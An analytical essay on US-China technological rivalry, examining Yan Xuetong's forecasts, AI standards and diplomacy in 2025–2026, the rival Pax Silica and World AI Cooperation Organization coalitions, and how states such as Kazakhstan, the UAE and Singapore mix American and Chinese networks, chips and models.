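The chip controls threaten a common standard in a way that the ban on Huawei did not. When Washington blocks Nvidia's chip sales, or Beijing discourages Chinese firms from buying the chips, Chinese programmers have a reason to build a rival to Nvidia's CUDA software. If they succeed, the two countries' AI software could diverge without any formal decision to separate it. The effect is limited because many developers use higher-level tools that can run on several makers' chips.

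China is also writing formal standards for AI. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, at the University of Turku in Finland, argue that latecomers have a better chance in new technologies such as AI, where the world has not yet settled on norms and institutions. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reported that China's national AI committee had 488 member organizations and 14 working groups, had published 15 national standards and was preparing more than 50 others. The committee is the Chinese counterpart of a joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, so its design gives little sign of a plan to break away.

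Unlike 5G standards, many AI standards define terms or set out how to test a system and manage its risks. Two chatbots that passed different tests can still exchange text. The division is more likely to come through law. AICGS notes that a standard can bind companies far beyond a country's borders once a large market's regulations refer to it, and that regulations on privacy or biased algorithms can add ethical values to it. A company that sells in both China and the United States might have to pass two sets of tests, which would be expensive but would not cut either country off from the other.

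### Who writes the wider rules

Yan is more pessimistic about political rules than his few remarks on standards would suggest. In Pekingnology's text of the Budapest lecture, he said that global order depends on values, norms and the distribution of power. In his Horizons essay, he adds that norms have the most influence on the type of order. He uses "power" in that essay mainly to mean the leadership of international institutions, which explains how he can call power decentralized in a world with two superpowers.

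| | Cold War | After the Cold War | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Capitalism against communism | Liberalism dominant | Populism against liberalism |
| Norms | Sovereignty | Human rights and open markets | Sovereignty and human rights, used selectively; trade barriers |
| Leadership of institutions | Shared by the United States and the Soviet Union | United States | Increasingly decentralized |

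Yan thinks shared norms are weakening because populism has undermined liberalism in the countries that used to promote it, and because the major powers apply norms when it suits them. During the war in Gaza, he writes, Western governments stressed Israel's sovereignty while Beijing stressed Palestinians' human rights, a reversal of their usual positions. As an economic example, he cites the American refusal to appoint judges to the WTO's appeals body.

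Yan is less clear about what is replacing the old norms. In Budapest he said that sovereignty and human rights had both lost influence over how governments behave. In the Horizons essay he says in one place that sovereignty has regained primacy and in another that sovereignty and human rights are in balance.

The return of sovereignty best describes what has happened to the internet. Hillary Clinton championed universal access to a single internet in 2010, but by 2020 Washington was trying to keep Chinese firms out of American networks. Yan notes that "digital sovereignty" is now a popular term around the world. The United States has thus moved towards a norm that China promoted first. This has divided the internet further, because each government uses its sovereignty to exclude the other's companies. Weakening norms therefore cannot fully explain fragmentation, because the growing acceptance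 of digital sovereignty also contributes to it.

Yan's own proposal is modest. He said in Budapest that Washington chooses which rules to follow according to its interests, and that China could work with other countries on rules for global issues that American interests do not dictate. He expected this to be difficult, since American allies might not support it. His later essay gives another reason for doubt. The development banks China helped to found, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank, largely copy existing norms because they work by consensus, which leaves little room for new rules. Beijing also insists that all 193 UN members must agree to international rules, which would rule out any text written by a smaller group.

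The idea has better prospects in digital trade, where China has accepted rules that it did not write alone. Qiu reports that China applied in 2021 to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement. China also belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade pact that bars members from blocking cross-border transfers of business data except for reasons such as public policy or security. In April 2022 the United States and six partners set up a rival forum on privacy rules for cross-border data, which Qiu sees as an attempt to leave out China and Russia. But the forum and the Asian pact overlap, since Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Singapore belong to both.

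Yan says little about rules for AI itself. In the Budapest lecture he treats AI as a source of wealth and security. In the Horizons essay he treats it as a weapon, and he expects unmanned systems to save soldiers' lives, kill more civilians and so encourage more attacks. He does not propose a rule against this in either text.

### Do values drive the rivalry?

Yan maintains that technology drives the rivalry, which would make arguments about democracy and free speech mostly for show. He points out that Washington works closely with Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, neither of them a democracy, and concludes that it uses ideology to gather support against China. At a Harvard event in 2020, he predicted that identities such as "the West" would vanish and that people would speak of "digitalized" and "under-connected" countries, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital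 Age*. That has not happened, and Yan still writes about "the West" in his 2025 essay.

Qiu, who works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the digital age has made differences over values sharper. They affect several kinds of rules:

- **Sovereignty:** China holds that each state governs its own part of cyberspace. The United States once described cyberspace as a global commons. It now accepts sovereignty in principle but disputes how far a government may control content.
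- **Who decides:** China wants governments to lead. The United States prefers a "multi-stakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil groups take part alongside governments.
- **Data:** China requires a security assessment before certain data can leave the country. The United States has argued at the WTO against making companies store data locally.

Asia Society's *Determining the Future of the Internet* traces such differences to an American emphasis on individual autonomy and a Chinese emphasis on collective order.

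Some of Qiu's evidence supports Yan's argument. Free movement of data suits American companies, which dominate the market for digital platforms in most countries. Washington also said little when India cut off the internet in Kashmir for 550 days. Qiu argues that values give the United States a justification for containing China, which is close to Yan's view of ideology as a tool. The study is much less critical of China, and presents Chinese controls on content simply as a way of upholding the law and national security.

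Yan and Qiu are partly answering different questions, since Yan wants to know why the governments compete and Qiu is more interested in what their rules contain. A government may support a data rule because it helps domestic companies, but the rule still affects what people can read and who can watch them. The disagreement matters most for predicting how long disputes over speech and data will last. If Yan is right, they should fade once the technological contest is settled, whereas Qiu's view implies that they will continue after it.

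The timing supports Qiu's explanation, because Beijing and Washington were arguing about values before they were serious technological rivals. China set out its idea of internet sovereignty in a white paper in June 2010, the same year that Clinton was promoting a single internet, and its technology industry was still far weaker than America's. Yan's explanation fits the chip controls better, since they restrict computing power regardless of what a Chinese company plans to publish with it.

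### AI diplomacy in 2026

In the Horizons essay, Yan forecast that governments would talk about global governance without taking meaningful action. AI is a good test of this forecast because both superpowers have said a lot about governing it. Geopolitical Monitor noted that China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, at almost the same time as the Trump administration released its own strategy, *Winning the Race*. The titles suggest different priorities, since China's refers to global governance and the American one to a race.

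A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Guterres praised the governance initiative that Xi Jinping had launched in 2023 and called for all of humanity to shape AI (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). Such a speech gives China some recognition as a host for discussions about AI but places no obligations on anybody.

The two governments made more practical progress in September, when the United States followed a summit by announcing a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is slight evidence against Yan's pessimism about governance, although it fits his forecast that the superpowers would build a mechanism to manage their competition by 2035. A channel can be useful without any agreement on values, provided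 that both sides respond when contacted.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a firmer commitment that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks, so neither government has a text to hold the other to.

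## How smaller states choose, and whether two technological spheres form

Whether digital technology splits in two depends largely on other countries, because both superpowers need customers, suppliers and hosts for their data centres. Many smaller states hedge by keeping useful ties with both superpowers to avoid depending on either. Yan has changed his mind several times about how long they can continue to do this.

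In *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age*, an abstract for a webinar in September 2020, Yan (2020) expected most countries to hedge. He also expected China and the United States to treat each country according to its policy on communications technology. Such treatment would make hedging less likely, because if a superpower judges the whole relationship by whose telephone equipment a country buys, it will tend to see every large contract as taking sides.

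By April 2023 Yan thought East Asia was tilting towards the United States. Countries there, including Japan and South Korea, had relied on China for their economies and on the United States for security. But in 2022 the Biden administration launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a cooperation agreement that included India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Yan told the entrepreneurs that these countries still relied on Washington for security but relied less on China for trade. He made the same argument in an article for China-US Focus that May.

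The framework is weak evidence for a tilt. It cut no tariffs, so it gave Asian exporters no better access to American customers, and its Southeast Asian members stayed in their trade pact with China. Abdullah (2026) still describes that pact and another, the CPTPP, as central pillars of the regional economy. Yan also counted Thailand and the Philippines as members that were not American allies, although both have been treaty allies since the 1950s.

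In a December 2023 interview, published in English as *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 1)*, Yan conceded that many East Asian countries had stopped hedging and were choosing sides, contrary to his forecast. He advised Beijing to focus its diplomacy mainly on its neighbourhood.

Each year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, businesspeople and others in Southeast Asia which superpower they would choose if they had to. In 2023, 61 per cent chose the United States. China was just ahead in 2024, with 50.5 per cent, and the United States led again in 2025, with 52.3 per cent. Countries differed widely. In the 2024 survey, about three-quarters of Malaysian respondents chose China, while more than four-fifths of Filipino respondents chose the United States. Only 8 per cent of all respondents thought that Southeast Asia actually had to choose one.

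China's neighbours have reasons both to trade with it and to keep their distance. Kulkarni and Samudra (2026), in *Managing Strategic Competition and Cooperation in the Asia Pacific*, find that China's place in regional supply chains is making it a major economic power there, while its coercion in the South China Sea keeps its neighbours sceptical.

Donald Trump's re-election changed Yan's forecast again. The newsletter csloh, which collected his statements from December 2023 to December 2024, reports that he expected Trump's isolationism and protectionism to open rifts among American allies, who would balance more carefully between the United States and China. He expected China to gain because America's foreign relations would worsen, with little improvement in China's own.

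### How Yan scored his earlier forecasts

Yan's book *Inertia of History* (2013) made 298 predictions about what the world would look like by 2023. Scholars assessed them at a Tsinghua seminar in January 2024, and Yan then published the results. Two predictions could not be checked for lack of data. Another earned half a point because Yan had said that China and the United States would have the most internet users, but India had overtaken the United States. The total score was 243.5 out of the 296 that could be checked, or 82.3 per cent.

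By his own benchmarks, a score above 65 per cent shows that the method is scientifically sound, one above 75 per cent makes the forecasts useful for reference, and one near 85 per cent approaches practical value. For comparison, he put the accuracy of weather forecasts at over 95 per cent one day ahead and around 70 per cent four days ahead.

The comparison doesn't account for how hard the predictions were. A forecaster in a desert who always predicts dry weather will be right more than 95 per cent of the time without any skill. Suppose that 200 of Yan's 296 predictions were near-certainties, such as that a large country would stay large, and that he got all of them right. He would then have been right about 43.5 of the other 96, or 45 per cent. The total doesn't show whether his real record looks like this. An outside judge would need to score the predictions against a simple rival forecast,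 such as "nothing much will change".

Yan partly recognizes the problem. He writes that a correct prediction adds little if most people already expected it, citing his own forecast that China would pull further ahead of the other major powers. He also admits that he overestimated China's growth, which he blames on national pride, and underestimated populism. He failed to foresee that China would lose its place as America's largest trading partner, or that the Philippines would clash with China more sharply at sea. Most of the errors fell in 2022 and 2023, so he recommends splitting a ten-year forecast in half and trusting the second half less.

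Yan says the book's forecasts were most accurate on the relative strength of the major powers, which changes slowly. They were less accurate on how other countries would respond. He had expected Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to seek better relations with China as it grew stronger, but they became less cooperative. The book's overall score of 82 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how reliable his forecasts are about which countries will side with whom.

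### Allies, and the states Yan expects to move by 2035

Yan was long the best-known Chinese critic of non-alignment, Beijing's policy of having no formal allies. A 2012 essay published by the Carnegie Endowment, apparently by him, argued that American diplomacy had outmanoeuvred this policy. It also argued that China might change the balance of power within ten years but could not make the world bipolar without a formal alliance with Russia. China and Russia formed no such alliance, yet Yan dates the start of the bipolar world to about 2019. Either alliances matter less to polarity than the essay claimed, or the world is less bipolar than Yan now thinks.

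In his latest book, Yan expects China to remain non-aligned but still do better. By 2035, he writes, the United States will lose its obvious advantage in relations with the major powers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American allies helped the United States contain China because China had not condemned Russia. Yan expects these allies to tire of the war and put trade with China first. He thinks most countries will have to choose between the superpowers for a long time, but will commonly do so issue by issue.

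| State | Where Yan expects it to stand in 2035 | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firmly with China | Sees the United States as its main cyber threat and needs Chinese technology |
| Russia | With China | Needs help with a backward digital economy, and the West will not give it |
| France, Germany | Fairly neutral | Less trust in American policy, more interest in trade with China |
| Japan | Leaning towards the United States | Depends on American military protection |
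| India, United Kingdom | Leaning towards the United States | Closer strategic ties, but less will to join in containing China |

Even if every forecast in this table comes true, the United States will keep more of these states than China does. India, Japan and Britain together have more than twice the economic output of Brazil and Russia. Yan forecasts a smaller American lead, with friends who do less. He also hedges almost every sentence with "may", which will make the new book harder to score than the old one, because a prediction that Brazil "may firmly choose China's side" cannot turn out wrong.

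The cases of Brazil and Japan show how Yan thinks two technological spheres could form. A government first considers who threatens it and who protects it, then adopts its protector's digital standards. Sharing those standards leads it to trade digitally with the protector's side. If that is right, a country's networks, chips and AI should all come from the side that provides its security.

### Pax Silica and China's rival organization

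The United States has been trying to organize such a side since 11 December 2025, when it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of chips, AI models and critical minerals. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the other founders as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Several of them control something essential to chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

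By June 2026 Pax Silica had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, as IANS's *AI security* (2026) reported. The statement's signatories commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Neither the group's own text nor the AI statement is binding. Practical work so far consists of projects such as an economic security zone in the Philippines and $50 million for a logistics platform in Panama. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* calls the initiative a logical successor to the CHIPS Act, though still in its infancy.

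When Pax Silica launched, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others" (Lokmat Times, *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). Eight months later, its officials had taken a much harder line in a draft letter to the 35 signatories, warning that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations (Martina, 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. The draft did not mention China, and Martina could not establish when or whether Washington would send it.

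They meant the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 members, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded to the leaked letter by saying that all countries had the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Tang's *Forcing Others to Pick Sides in AI Gains No Support* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the American demand "tech hegemonism" and predicted that it would leave the United States with few allies.

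Beijing's position is consistent with non-alignment, and it is also convenient. The superpower with fewer allies gains most when nobody has to choose.

China has a more specific complaint about Panama, where the American platform would check the origin, custody and legal compliance of cargo for AI infrastructure, chips and critical minerals. Another spokesperson criticized "exclusive groupings" when asked about reports that the platform served to control supply chains and block Chinese technology (Xinhua, *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development*, 2026). The United States said the project was still under evaluation. But a system like this could separate the two sides more than declarations do, because a port that checks the origin of goods can also refuse them.

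The membership lists are weaker evidence of two camps than they seem. In mid-August Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, but if 24 and 29 countries had joined at random from the 193 members of the United Nations, the lists would share only about four names. The groups also do different jobs. Yurieva, a political scientist, describes the American coalition as built around infrastructure and the Chinese one as built around governance, so countries with chip factories have had more reason to join the American coalition, and countries that want a voice in the rules have had more reason to join the Chinese one.

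Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese initiatives because it needs technology from each superpower and a say in how the world governs AI, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (October 2026). It also has large reserves of critical minerals, which Washington badly wants after China used its own near-monopolies as a weapon in the tariff war. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, reports growing pressure on the country to choose. Kazakhstan is the one country that has plainly ignored the American threat of expulsion, and the threat is weakest there because the United States would lose a supplier by carrying it out.

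### Networks, chips and models from different sides

Joining an international group requires little of a government, so membership is weak evidence of a technological sphere, meaning a group of states whose networks, hardware and AI depend mainly on one superpower. What those states buy would be better evidence.

The United Arab Emirates buys technology from both the United States and China. Its main AI company, G42, said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of advanced Nvidia chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. The country has moved firmly towards the United States in its data centres, but its mobile operators built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an AI model that they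 built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

Singapore, another founder of Pax Silica, has made a similar choice about models. Its largest mobile operators chose the Nordic firms Ericsson and Nokia for their main 5G networks in 2020. In 2025 its national AI programme used Qwen as the base for a new version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions had used American models. Malaysia has mixed suppliers within a single layer. Ericsson equipped its first 5G network, and the operator of the second chose the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

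Yan's account of 2023 lists Thailand and Malaysia among the countries tilting towards Washington. Both are awkward cases for that account, because Chinese scholars writing in *The Belt and Road Initiative and China’s Breakthrough* use them to show how China can get round American restrictions, through 5G in Thailand and industrial parks in Malaysia. These scholars advise Beijing to spread its 5G and other standards across the region, transfer skills as well as equipment, and train local workers. Like Yan, they expect purchases to turn into lasting ties, but they assume that China has to earn those ties project by project.

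AI models create the weakest ties. The leading Chinese ones are mostly open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Xi Jinping has promoted this as an alternative to American dominance. Open-weight models appeal to small states because the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy or see what people type into it. The same features make the models a poor means of control. A company that has built a service on Qwen can move it to an American model far more easily than a phone company can replace its masts.

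Users become dependent later, when they want the next version. Martina reports that Beijing is weighing restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models for national security reasons. Existing copies would keep working but fall behind month by month. China, too, could then set conditions on access for governments that had planned their public services around its models.

These cases do not fit Yan's chain from security to standards to trade well. The Emirates and Singapore both have close military ties with the United States, and both use Chinese AI models. The chain works better for chips, where Washington can attach conditions to each sale and no other supplier is as good. In buying those chips, the Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese hardware in its data centres, but the Emirates kept Huawei in its phone networks. Washington appears to have forced a choice on data-centre hardware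 but not on phone networks or AI models.

### How much room is left

Contin Trillo-Figueroa (2025), in *The Mausoleum of Multilateralism*, would call most of this an illusion of choice. The essay describes an "orbital bipolarity" in which only the United States and China have enough economic, technological and military weight to set the terms. Every other state circles one or both of them because it needs their markets, investment or protection. Europe writes regulations but relies on America for defence, and Russia has nuclear weapons but needs Chinese money. On this view, states' decisions can be predicted from what they need, even if they may feel that they are deciding freely.

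The essay then makes large exceptions to this. It credits Ankara, Riyadh, Delhi, Jakarta and Brasília with more autonomy than Europe, and it says that the system now rewards ambiguity, so that a state can sign a defence deal with Washington and a trade memorandum with Beijing in the same week. If five important capitals can play the superpowers off against each other, need alone does not determine how states choose. A predictable state may also still have a choice, just as a shopper who always buys the cheaper of two brands benefits from there being two.

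The argument is stronger as a claim about who makes the rules. Singapore can choose between Chinese and American models, but it cannot build one from scratch that competes with the best of either. Small Asian states prospered by taking world prices as given and obeying common rules, but obeying the rules protects a small country only while large ones do the same. Quah (2026) argues in *The Evolving Development Landscape of Asia and Pacific* that rivalry between the great powers now calls the benefits of this strategy into question.

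Some smaller states have more room to choose than others. Kazakhstan has minerals, and the Emirates have money and cheap energy for data centres. A poor country with nothing scarce to sell can still download a Chinese model, but it has little to offer in exchange for Nvidia chips. Yan expects smaller countries to lose influence, which is more plausible for poor countries like this than for the Gulf states.

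Brazil will be a good test of the two accounts because they disagree about it. Yan expects it to side firmly with China and adopt Chinese standards by 2035, whereas Contin Trillo-Figueroa names it among the states that bargain with both powers. If Brazil is still buying American cloud services and chips alongside Chinese networks in the early 2030s, Yan will have made the same mistake as in 2013, when he assumed that other countries would follow the balance of power.
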